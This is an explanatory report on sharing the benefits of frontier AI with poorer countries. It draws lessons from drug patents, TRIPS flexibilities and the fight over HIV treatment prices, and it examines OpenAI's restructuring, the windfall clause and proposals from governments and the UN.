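# Sharing the benefits of frontier AI: what the fight over access to medicines teaches

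## Background: AI benefit sharing and drug patents

AI benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to give people and countries that do not build advanced artificial intelligence a share of its economic and social gains. AI companies, governments and the United Nations have promised or proposed it in various forms. If advanced AI enriches a few firms and the states that host them, keeping any of these promises will require those firms and states to give up something valuable when few others can force them to. The closest large body of experience with this problem comes from medicine. Since the late 1990s, patients, campaigners, governments and drug companies have fought over how to get patented treatments, above all for HIV, to countries that could not pay the original prices.

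People disagree about whether anyone needs to share AI on purpose. Bill Gates, whose foundation pays for much health work in poor countries, said in Rwanda in July 2026 that AI on its "normal course" would benefit "a very narrow part of the world", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). He blamed the profit motive, customers' ability to pay and the location of data centres. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) repeats the warning. These are predictions by people who campaign for a remedy, and some evidence suggests otherwise. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) noted that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2, and that prices for using the leading models were falling. If that continues, markets may spread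 much of AI's benefit without anyone promising to share it.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Their reasons include human rights, the unfairness of letting birthplace decide a person's prospects, and what every inventor owes to knowledge developed around the world. They leave open which institutions should meet this claim, which they consider an empirical question. The record on access to medicines provides evidence for answering it.

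### What there is to share, and why anyone would

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, define benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Because it covers only "efforts", the definition excludes the ordinary spread of a product through markets. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make the same distinction in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*.

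A company or state can help others develop AI by sharing computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. Several governments might pay for a common pool of computers, much as European states pay for the particle physics laboratory CERN. A company can also share access to finished systems by offering them as applications, letting other software use them over the internet, or releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A third option is to share money, which could come from company profits, from taxes that governments pass on as aid, or from shares in AI companies that an international fund would hold. The best-known proposal for sharing money is the windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large.

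Supporters of sharing AI's benefits have different aims. Development agencies hope for economic growth in poorer countries. Governments that fear dependence on foreign systems want technological self-determination, the capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own needs. States at the frontier have geopolitical aims, and may offer AI to win allies and export markets, to draw other countries into common safety rules, or to persuade a rival that losing the AI race would not be a disaster.

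The form of benefit sharing depends largely on the motive. Cash may help a poor household more than computer chips would, but it does little for a government that wants its own AI industry. These aims can conflict when the benefit is cloud computing, meaning rented access to remote machines. The provider can expand or withdraw that access at will. Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility as a practical advantage, but also warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to put pressure on countries that come to rely on it.

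*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution, the transfer of technology, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The GovAI definition is easier to use in a comparison with medicines because it lets us ask who received what before asking whether the sharing was wise.

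### The economics of a patented drug

With a patent, a government gives an inventor the exclusive right to make and sell an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor publishes how it works. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use two stories to help show what a patent does. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept the design secret for more than three generations. This secrecy did harm without any patent. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo patented it, but the patent did no harm because the company chose not to enforce it and let every other carmaker use the design without payment.

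Drug companies do enforce their patents, because of how their costs are structured. The originator, the company that brings a new medicine to market, pays for years of research and clinical trials, including trials of candidates that fail. After that, each additional pill usually costs little to make. Another manufacturer, having paid for none of the research, can sell a copy, or generic, for slightly more than the cost of production. If generics arrived on the first day, the originator would never recover its outlay, and investors would put their money elsewhere. *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that exclusivity for a limited time encourages private investment in high-risk research.

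While the monopoly lasts, the price depends on what buyers will pay. Correa (2018), in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, gives the example of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C treatment that could cost as much as $84,000 per patient in countries where a patent protected it. Correa expected a price below $300 where there was no valid patent.

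Such pricing can leave out most patients. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and $100 per patient to make. One million patients in rich countries can each pay $5,000, and ten million in poor countries can each pay $150. If the company must set a single world price, it earns $4.9 billion above production costs by charging $5,000. At $150, it would reach all eleven million patients but earn only $550 million, which is less than the drug cost to develop. So the company charges $5,000 and ten million people go without, although each of them could have paid more than the treatment costs to make. If it could charge $5,000 in rich countries and $150 in poor ones, it would earn $5.4 billion and everyone would get the drug. It would still earn $4.9 billion if it left the poor countries to generic makers.

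On these numbers, nearly all of the reward for invention comes from rich buyers, so supplying poor countries cheaply need not destroy it. But this works only if the markets stay separate. If cheap pills reach rich countries, or if governments there start to demand the low price, the company stands to lose far more than it could ever earn from the poor. Middle-income countries also fit the example badly, because they have both rich and poor patients and companies expect real profits there.

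### What TRIPS changed, and the ways round a high price

For most of the twentieth century, each state decided how to protect inventions. Some, including India, granted no patents on medicines as products, so local companies could lawfully copy foreign drugs. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) ended most of this freedom when it took effect in 1995. Countries had to accept it to belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to *Public Health and access to medicine. Pharmaceutical industry's role* (2019), TRIPS fixed the term of a patent at 20 years from the application and gave countries ten years to bring their laws into line. Only the least-developed members were exempt from the duty to protect medicines. Supporters had argued that stronger protection would lead to more new drugs, but Correa observes that the number of approvals per year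 fell. This decline does not confirm the supporters' prediction, though too many other things affect approvals for it to prove that TRIPS slowed invention.

TRIPS left governments certain rights to limit patents, and lawyers call these rights the TRIPS flexibilities. The most famous is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a payment. Researchers at Boston University (2025) point out that Article 31 of the agreement lets governments choose their own grounds for granting one, so long as they follow its procedures, although many people think of it as a measure for emergencies. WTO members confirmed this freedom to choose the grounds in a declaration at Doha in November 2001, after industry and rich countries, especially the United States, had opposed the first attempts to use the right.

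Article 31 also restricted the export of drugs made under a compulsory licence, so a country without drug factories could not make use of its right to issue one. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on how countries of the Global South might influence AI governance, describes how the WTO addressed this in August 2003 by allowing these countries to import generics made under a compulsory licence in another country, subject to administrative conditions.

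Rich countries issue compulsory licences too. Correa cites a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice let Merck keep selling an HIV drug on which Shionogi held a patent. The campaign group HAI reports research that attributes more than half of the past decade's compulsory licences to high-income countries.

A compulsory licence covers only the patent, a limit that will matter for AI. The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, notes that the compulsory licensing rules in TRIPS give governments no way to make a company share its trade secrets. A competent chemist can often make an ordinary pill without those secrets, but for a vaccine the missing know-how may be a bigger obstacle than the patent.

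Companies try to prolong monopolies by patenting small changes to old drugs, such as a new crystalline form. Governments can refuse these patents. They can also permit parallel imports, in which buyers import a patented product from a country where its owner sells it for less.

A voluntary licence is the patent owner's permission for others to make the product, often for sale only in countries that the licence names. The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body founded in 2010, negotiates such licences and passes them on to generic makers. Pooling lets generic companies with licences from several originators combine the drugs, as a practitioner explains in Managing IP's *Medicines Patent Pool model increases access to medicine with solid business case*. The most widely used HIV treatment, TLD, is one such combination, and CERDI (2026), a French centre for development research, puts the pool's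 supply at 286 million packs of 30 tablets across 108 countries. But the owner decides where the licence applies. In Make Medicines Affordable's *Alimatravir Should Cost $3 a Year*, campaigners object that Merck's licence for an HIV drug leaves out Brazil and other countries, and urge those governments to use compulsory licences.

Under tiered pricing, the seller charges poorer countries less for the same product. This requires no second manufacturer or government order, and the seller can stop at any time. Parallel imports undermine it, because traders can buy the product cheaply in one country and resell it where the price is higher. Donors can add money to any of these arrangements. In an advance market commitment, for example, they promise to buy a set quantity of a future product at a set price, so the manufacturer knows it will have customers.

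### Why people compare AI with medicines

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, has a cost structure similar to that of drugs. Developers spend heavily before anyone can use the product. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the computing power that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. Each further use is cheap by comparison. In early 2025, a month's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18. Control is also concentrated. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes frontier development as taking place mainly in two countries, the United States and China. Drug originators are also few and mostly based in rich countries.

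Several writers have considered applying tools from access to medicines to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom private firms serve badly. It gave Gavi, the alliance that promotes immunisation in poor countries, as an example. Before India's AI summit of February 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommended patent pools for critical AI techniques, citing the experience with medicines. Dennis and colleagues discussed tiered pricing, in which companies charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues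 doubted that companies would cut prices much further there, partly because some were already selling at a loss and users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount.

All this is still argument by analogy. A tool that worked on drugs will work on AI only if AI has the feature that the tool acts on. A compulsory licence, for example, would achieve little against a company that protects its model through secrecy rather than patents.

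### What different kinds of evidence can show

The text of a charter, contract or treaty shows who owes what to whom and whether anyone can enforce it, but not whether the parties do what they agreed to. The United Nations has long set rich countries a target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023.

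Historians who study a single case can trace the order of events and see how a company responded to a particular threat, but they have more trouble working out how much each cause contributed. HIV drug prices, for example, fell by more than 99 per cent, but generic competition, changes in law, protest and donor money all came within a few years of one another.

With data on many drugs and countries, statisticians can come closer to separating these causes. A researcher who described one such analysis in The Conversation found that the Medicines Patent Pool widened the supply of generics in developing countries without weakening the incentive to innovate. Because companies choose which drugs to license, licensed and unlicensed drugs may differ from the start, and studies like this have to account for that. Researchers also have to decide what to count. Correa warns that they could easily overestimate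 the use of TRIPS flexibilities if they included every patent application that a strict examiner rejected.

Nobody can yet observe how a race to build the most powerful AI ends, so theorists study it with mathematical models. The results depend on the models' assumptions, and changing an assumption can reverse them. Dennis and colleagues expect that a credible promise to share the gains could make a race less intense by leaving the losers better off. They also cite models in which sharing the technology itself brings a lagging state close enough to compete, so it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

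Surveys record what people say they think of an institution or a promise. They are the most direct evidence about legitimacy, which is the belief among those affected that an actor has the right to decide, whether or not they like the decision. But a person who approves of a sharing scheme in a survey may still vote against paying for it.

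## The texts of AI promises: who is bound to share what

In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said one of its aims was to ensure that AI's benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" (Fortune, 2026). This wording would be nearly useless as a contract, because OpenAI didn't specify how much anyone should receive, when, or what they could do if they got nothing.

A reader can find such gaps in any promise by asking who owes something, what triggers the duty, how much they owe and to whom, who can enforce the promise, and who can cancel it. A patent owner's licence to a generic drug maker has to settle most of these points, because either side may need to take the other to court. AI companies and governments have mostly promised to share without settling them.

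### OpenAI's Charter and its cap on profits

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits". OpenAI committed to use any influence it obtained over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore owes a duty to everyone, which begins when the company gains some say over how such systems are used. But it did not say how much it would share or who would enforce the commitment. OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put another party's interests first, and courts enforce it when that party sues, which humanity cannot do.

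OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, the subsidiary's operating agreement required it to advance the mission and the Charter above all else, which gave the Charter some contractual force.

OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could make no more than one hundred times their initial investment (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, *The Windfall Clause*, 2020). Someone who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap therefore had the trigger, the amount and the recipient that the Charter lacked. Its weakness was that the nonprofit, which controlled the company, could agree to give up its claim as long as the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee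 OpenAI as a charity, did not object. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the cap.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which will give it what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

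Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors had put in $10 billion, all under the hundredfold cap, so they could receive $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. If OpenAI paid its owners $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $130 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements would give the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion. The warrant would narrow the gap at high payouts, and new share issues would shrink the 26 per cent stake.

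The restructuring therefore weakened the nonprofit's claim in the scenario that most worries supporters of benefit sharing, where one company captures a vast share of the world's income. In return, the nonprofit got money it can spend much earlier. Not For Private Gain (2026) acknowledges both effects in a September update on OpenAI's compliance, but still regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public.

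### What the OpenAI Foundation has to give

Before they let the restructuring go ahead, the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, most of them about control. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before approving a change of mission. The company must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

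Not For Private Gain reviewed these concessions point by point. None that it describes requires the Foundation to give away a set sum or to spend money abroad. According to the group's summary, the California agreement instead has the Foundation hold its charitable assets in the state "for the benefit of Californians".

The attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks the agreements, and the Foundation can replace the company's directors, but the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI had not yet designated a second such director, which it had to do by late October. A health ministry in Malawi that thought the Foundation gave too little abroad could not invoke any agreement.

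Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, more than the assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. It had begun the year with about $14 million. Nearly all of this wealth is tied to one company, and its value could fall before the Foundation turns much of it into cash.

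In 2025 the Foundation gave away about $41 million, or $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end assets, though it had owned the stake for only two months. OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning society's capacity to withstand the harm AI might do. In March 2026 OpenAI added that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it towards the $25 billion.

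Giving has since sped up. In December 2026 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the grants approved in the previous eight months at $1 billion and the money paid out at several hundred million. The approved grants equal 0.6 per cent of the foundation's $167 billion in assets. Not For Private Gain points out that a private foundation would have to spend 5 per cent a year, which would be more than $8 billion on those assets. That rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation.

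The clearest record so far of who has benefited concerns Americans. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports grants of $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States, followed by a second round of $9.5 million. The Foundation has committed another $50 million to the fund for 2026. The medical research it funds could help patients everywhere. But if that research leads to new drugs, access in poor countries will depend, as it has with earlier medicines, on who holds the patents and what they charge, unless the Foundation attaches conditions to its grants.

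The Foundation's stake may be open to other claims. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5 per cent of their equity. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whether its own contribution would come from new or existing shares, including the Foundation's.

### Mission statements and other companies' pledges

Google DeepMind's mission, which Dennis and colleagues quote, is to "ensure AI benefits everyone" and to help solve humanity's biggest challenges. It has the same gaps as OpenAI's early filings, and the company can rewrite it at will.

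Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm is now one too. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In Delaware, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That could become a great deal of money, but the founders made the pledge as individuals, so the company owes nothing under it.

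Microsoft said in February 2026 that it was on pace to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to the Global South. As an investor, Microsoft expects a return, and it can charge for the services it builds. Countries may still gain from the data centres and training. Dennis and colleagues observe that some forms of benefit sharing also serve AI companies by expanding their presence in emerging markets. This commercial motive may make the spending more dependable, but it will tend to steer the money towards places with paying customers.

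Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also helped to found RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help American workers adapt to AI. According to Not For Private Gain, these three companies appeared to pay from their own corporate funds, while OpenAI's share came from its Foundation. The critics worry that a charity meant to benefit humanity may cover costs that OpenAI would otherwise have paid.

OpenAI's language has become looser. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* contrasts the Charter's "we commit" with the 2026 principles, in which OpenAI mainly offers suggestions to governments and the rest of the industry. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI writes that a good future cannot be one where a few institutions control "most of the upside", but it does not undertake to give up any particular part of its own share. The Charter is still on OpenAI's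 website, and the agreements with the attorneys general require the company to keep publishing it.

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to make this kind of goodwill legally binding. Under their windfall clause, an AI company would promise the money by contract, long before it had a serious prospect of earning it. The contract would be with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

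The payment depends on the company's annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band. Suppose a company earns $3 trillion in a year when gross world product is $120 trillion, so its share is 2.5 per cent. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative bands and rates, it would owe the following.

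| Band (share of world output) | Band in dollars | Profit in the band | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | up to $120 billion | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| 10–100% | above $12 trillion | none | 50% | $0 |
| Total | | $3 trillion | | $370.8 billion |

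The company would give away 12.4 per cent of its profits, or about $45 for every person alive. Nearly all of the payment would come from the third band. If its profits were $1.2 trillion, it would owe only $10.8 billion, less than 1 per cent.

The higher rate applies only to profits within a band, so the company always keeps more by earning more and has no reason to hold profits just under a threshold. Because the bands are tied to world output, general growth does not by itself trigger the clause. The 1 per cent band is meant to make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant the contract to bind it, since it will already have made small payments.

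#### Would it be legal?

Directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues base their answer mainly on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. Courts there defer to directors' business judgment and allow charitable gifts, on the theory that goodwill helps the company, but the gifts must be reasonable. Judges have taken guidance on what is reasonable from the tax code, which lets companies deduct donations of up to 10 per cent of taxable income.

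A payment of 12.4 per cent would exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should assess the promise as it stood when the directors made it, when a windfall was unlikely and distant. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of owing about $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, that obligation would have cost about $649 million in 2019. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave about $414 million in that year alone. O'Keefe and colleagues also compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. These eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but directors could reasonably grant them when the whole company was worth about $100 million.

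The argument is persuasive for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but it weakens as the chance grows. If the same payments were ten years away and 20 per cent likely to fall due, the same method would put their cost at about $340 billion, which directors would struggle to defend as ordinary philanthropy. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall became more likely, and by their own reasoning the legal defence would weaken at the same time.

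#### Would it ever pay out?

Some critics doubt that any company will earn enough to trigger the clause. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made enough to reach the second band, and Apple's profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output. EconoTimes put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in November 2026. With world output at $120 trillion, OpenAI would owe nothing even if all of that revenue were profit. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that they designed the clause for unlikely events and that other situations need other policies.

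That is a fair reply, but it leaves a large gap. Ten AI companies that each earned $100 billion would make $1 trillion in total, and none would owe anything. AI could enormously enrich a small industry and a few countries without any single company reaching the third band. The clause insures against one company making enormous profits, but it does little about an ordinary oligopoly, which is how the drug industry has long been organised.

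A company might also try to avoid its obligation. It might book its profits in a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group. It might pay the money out to shareholders first, but the law allows dividends only from what remains after debts, and a binding clause creates a debt. It might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller.

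New share issues are harder to deal with. Investors may prefer companies that have not signed the Windfall Clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a version in which new investors' shares would have first claim on windfall profits. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how this could greatly reduce what the company has promised to give. If a company has 80 shares and the clause takes half the profits attached to them, issuing 10 new shares outside the clause cuts the maximum payment from 50 per cent of profits to 44.4 per cent. Issuing 80 would cut it to 25 per cent.

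*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, warns that if the company refused to pay, a court might award damages instead of ordering it to carry out the clause. The post recommends stating in the contract that such an order is the main remedy, and basing the promise on a special class of shares that the distributor could not buy elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that a company owing large sums would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten the officials who were supposed to make it pay. They propose giving distributors a stake in the company, and access to any AI that would otherwise give the company an advantage in court.

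The texts leave the recipients mostly undecided. The distributor could give every state an equal share, pay per person, or help poorer countries first. A company can also have trouble finding a willing recipient. In 1946 Union Minière, a mining company that had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare there. The governor declined for fear of drawing attention to how much the company had earned.

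Governments could tax the profits instead. In an earlier, shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) conceded that taxation might be better overall, but saw two advantages in a contract. Campaigners have to persuade only a few companies and don't first need to win a political majority. The money can also cross borders, whereas governments usually spend taxes at home. For people outside the United States and China, this second advantage is the idea's main attraction.

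O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing the clause would immediately earn a company goodwill from its staff and the public, and might ward off harsher taxes or expropriation later. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to argue that signing early could leave every competing firm better off. But O'Keefe and colleagues were "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause, and no major AI developer is known to have signed one. If one did, the company and the distributor could later agree to change the contract, much as OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim under the cap.

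### Offers from governments and the United Nations

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build the skills, data and computing power to use AI. He has no power to tax, so the fund depends on voluntary contributions. The sum is less than 2 per cent of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025, and one year's donation from the company in the windfall example would cover it more than 120 times over.

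In February 2026 governments at India's AI summit endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI more widely. The declaration is a political statement, so a government that ignores it may be embarrassed but breaks no law. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. China presented it as a way to help developing countries share in AI, but did not specify how much China or any other member would owe.

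The United States has offered to sell its technology. Also in July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with support from federal lenders. Foreign buyers may get better systems sooner and on easier credit. But the US government chooses which exports to support, and a later president can withdraw the order. Dennis and colleagues report that officials in the Trump administration saw wider access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. They add that US export controls on advanced chips restrict the spread of AI resources.

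A group that included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposed a more formal arrangement, the Frontier AI Collaborative, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It would be a partnership of governments and companies that distributes AI to people whom private firms serve badly. The group modelled it on Gavi, the Global Fund (which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes) and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, a precedent for sharing a technology that can also do great harm.

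The researchers foresaw that systems powerful enough to be useful might be too dangerous to distribute widely, and that many countries would lack the infrastructure and training to use them. They did not settle who would pay or whether companies would have to hand over their best models, and without those terms the Collaborative would bind an AI company no more than a mission statement does.

Some researchers and campaigners have drafted AI treaties with articles on benefit sharing. Unlike the declarations, a treaty can bind the states that ratify it, but a binding article may still leave open how much they must share. Article 66.2 of TRIPS requires rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed members, but it sets no quantity, so a government can comply with very modest programmes. A draft AI treaty that obliged states to "share benefits"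 without fixing a sum or a way to settle disputes would probably have the same weakness.

### What is binding, funded or only declared

The texts with legal force mostly govern who controls a company, and the larger sums rest on decisions that the giver can reverse. The sums also differ in kind. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is a charitable pledge backed by assets, Microsoft's $50 billion is corporate investment, and the American export programme supports sales. The UN fund would be a gift to developing countries, but only if donors paid into it. Drug companies' pledges during the COVID-19 pandemic raise the same questions about who can hold a giver to its word. The table gives the answers to the six questions.

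| Text and status | Who owes | Trigger | How much | To whom | Who can enforce | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap (binding until 2025) | OpenAI's for-profit arm | Investors reach their cap | All profit above it | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, if attorneys general do not object; ended in 2025 |
| OpenAI's agreements with two states (binding) | OpenAI and its Foundation | In force since the restructuring | No minimum for giving | The mission and the public | Attorneys general | The parties |
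| OpenAI Foundation's pledges (partly funded) | The Foundation | Its own grant decisions | $25 billion, with at least $1 billion in the first year | Health, AI resilience, jobs, communities | No recipient until it has a grant agreement | The Foundation's board |
| Microsoft's Global South investment (corporate spending) | Microsoft | Its own investment decisions | $50 billion by the end of the decade | Countries where it invests | Only partners with contracts | Microsoft |
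| US AI export programme (public support for sales) | US agencies | An approved export package | Varies by deal | Foreign buyers | Parties to each deal | The president |
| OpenAI's Charter (declared) | OpenAI | Influence over AGI | Not stated | Everyone | No one named | OpenAI, within its agreements with the two states |
| Google DeepMind's mission (declared) | Google DeepMind | None | Not stated | Everyone | No one | The company |
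| Windfall clause (proposed; binding if signed) | Companies that sign | Profits above 0.1% of world output | 1% to 50% of profits in each higher band | Humanity, through a distributor | The distributor, in court | Both parties together |
| UN capacity fund (proposed) | Voluntary donors | A donor's decision | $3 billion target | Developing countries | No one, before a donor signs | Each donor |
| India summit declaration (declared) | Governments that endorsed it | None | Not stated | Countries in general | No one | Each government |
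| World AI Cooperation Organization (as China proposed it) | Future members | Joining | Not stated | Members, especially developing countries | Not settled | Not settled |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (proposed) | Governments and companies that join | Joining | Not stated | Underserved societies | Not settled | Not settled |

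## A case history: how HIV treatment became affordable

In May 2000 five drug companies, including Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb, promised under the Accelerating Access Initiative to cut the prices of their HIV drugs in poor countries. Like most promises about AI, this one was open-ended. The companies declined to say how large the cuts would be and bargained with each government separately. Baker's *Access to Medicines Activism* (2020) reports that only 35,500 patients were getting drugs through the initiative by March 2002. By 2026, 29 million people in developing countries were on treatment, according to *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the yearly report of UNAIDS, the UN programme on AIDS. Discounts from the companies that originally developed the drugs explain little of that growth.

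### The years without treatment

In 1996 researchers announced at a conference in Vancouver that a combination of antiretrovirals, drugs that stop HIV from multiplying, could turn a fatal infection into a chronic illness. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by 47 per cent in the first year. The treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, and almost nobody except the patent owners sold it.

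Most people with HIV lived in Africa, where about one in a thousand of them was receiving treatment in 2000. 't Hoen (2025) recalls in *The Role of Activism in Shaping Law and Policies that Support Access* that HIV was killing 8,000 people a day in the developing world in 1999. By one estimate, 12 million Africans with HIV died in the decade after effective treatment appeared. Cheap drugs alone would not have saved all of them, since many countries also lacked clinics, laboratories and money.

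Drug companies had used that point themselves. In 1991 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the heads of 18 companies to be flexible about prices in poor countries. According to Baker, over the next two years the industry replied by stressing its research mission and questioning whether African health services could cope. Brazil soon provided evidence against the second argument. Its national programme offered treatment widely, at first mostly with local copies of drugs that were unpatented there, and its doctors treated patients safely with limited laboratory monitoring. But Brazil was much richer than most of Africa, so sceptics could still doubt that the poorest countries would manage.

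The price also kept HIV drugs off the WHO's list of essential medicines, which governments use to decide what to buy. Until 2002, the WHO required listed medicines to be affordable. After it dropped this condition, campaigners could argue that if a drug was essential, someone had to make it affordable.

### A dollar a day

Cipla, an Indian generic company, could lawfully copy the drugs because India granted no patents on medicines as products until 2005. In September 2000 its head, Yusuf Hamied, told a European Commission conference in Brussels that Cipla would sell a three-drug combination for $800 per person per year. The politicians present did nothing. James Love, an American campaigner, asked Hamied to go lower, and in February 2001 Cipla offered the combination for as little as $350, or about a dollar a day. Baker gives the originators' price six months earlier as $10,439, and by February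 2001 the lowest price they had published for the same drugs was about $1,000.

A donor with $1 billion could buy a year's drugs for about 96,000 people at $10,439 each, or for nearly 2.9 million at $350. A programme for a whole continent had looked absurdly expensive, but at the lower price it cost about as much as other things rich governments paid for.

Indian companies also combined three drugs, stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine, into one pill, which was easier to take and to ship. Three companies controlled the patents on these drugs in rich countries, so selling a combined pill there would have required all three to agree. No pill that combined three drugs from different owners reached the American market until 2006. Indian patients therefore had a more convenient product than Americans did, partly because India had no patents on the ingredients.

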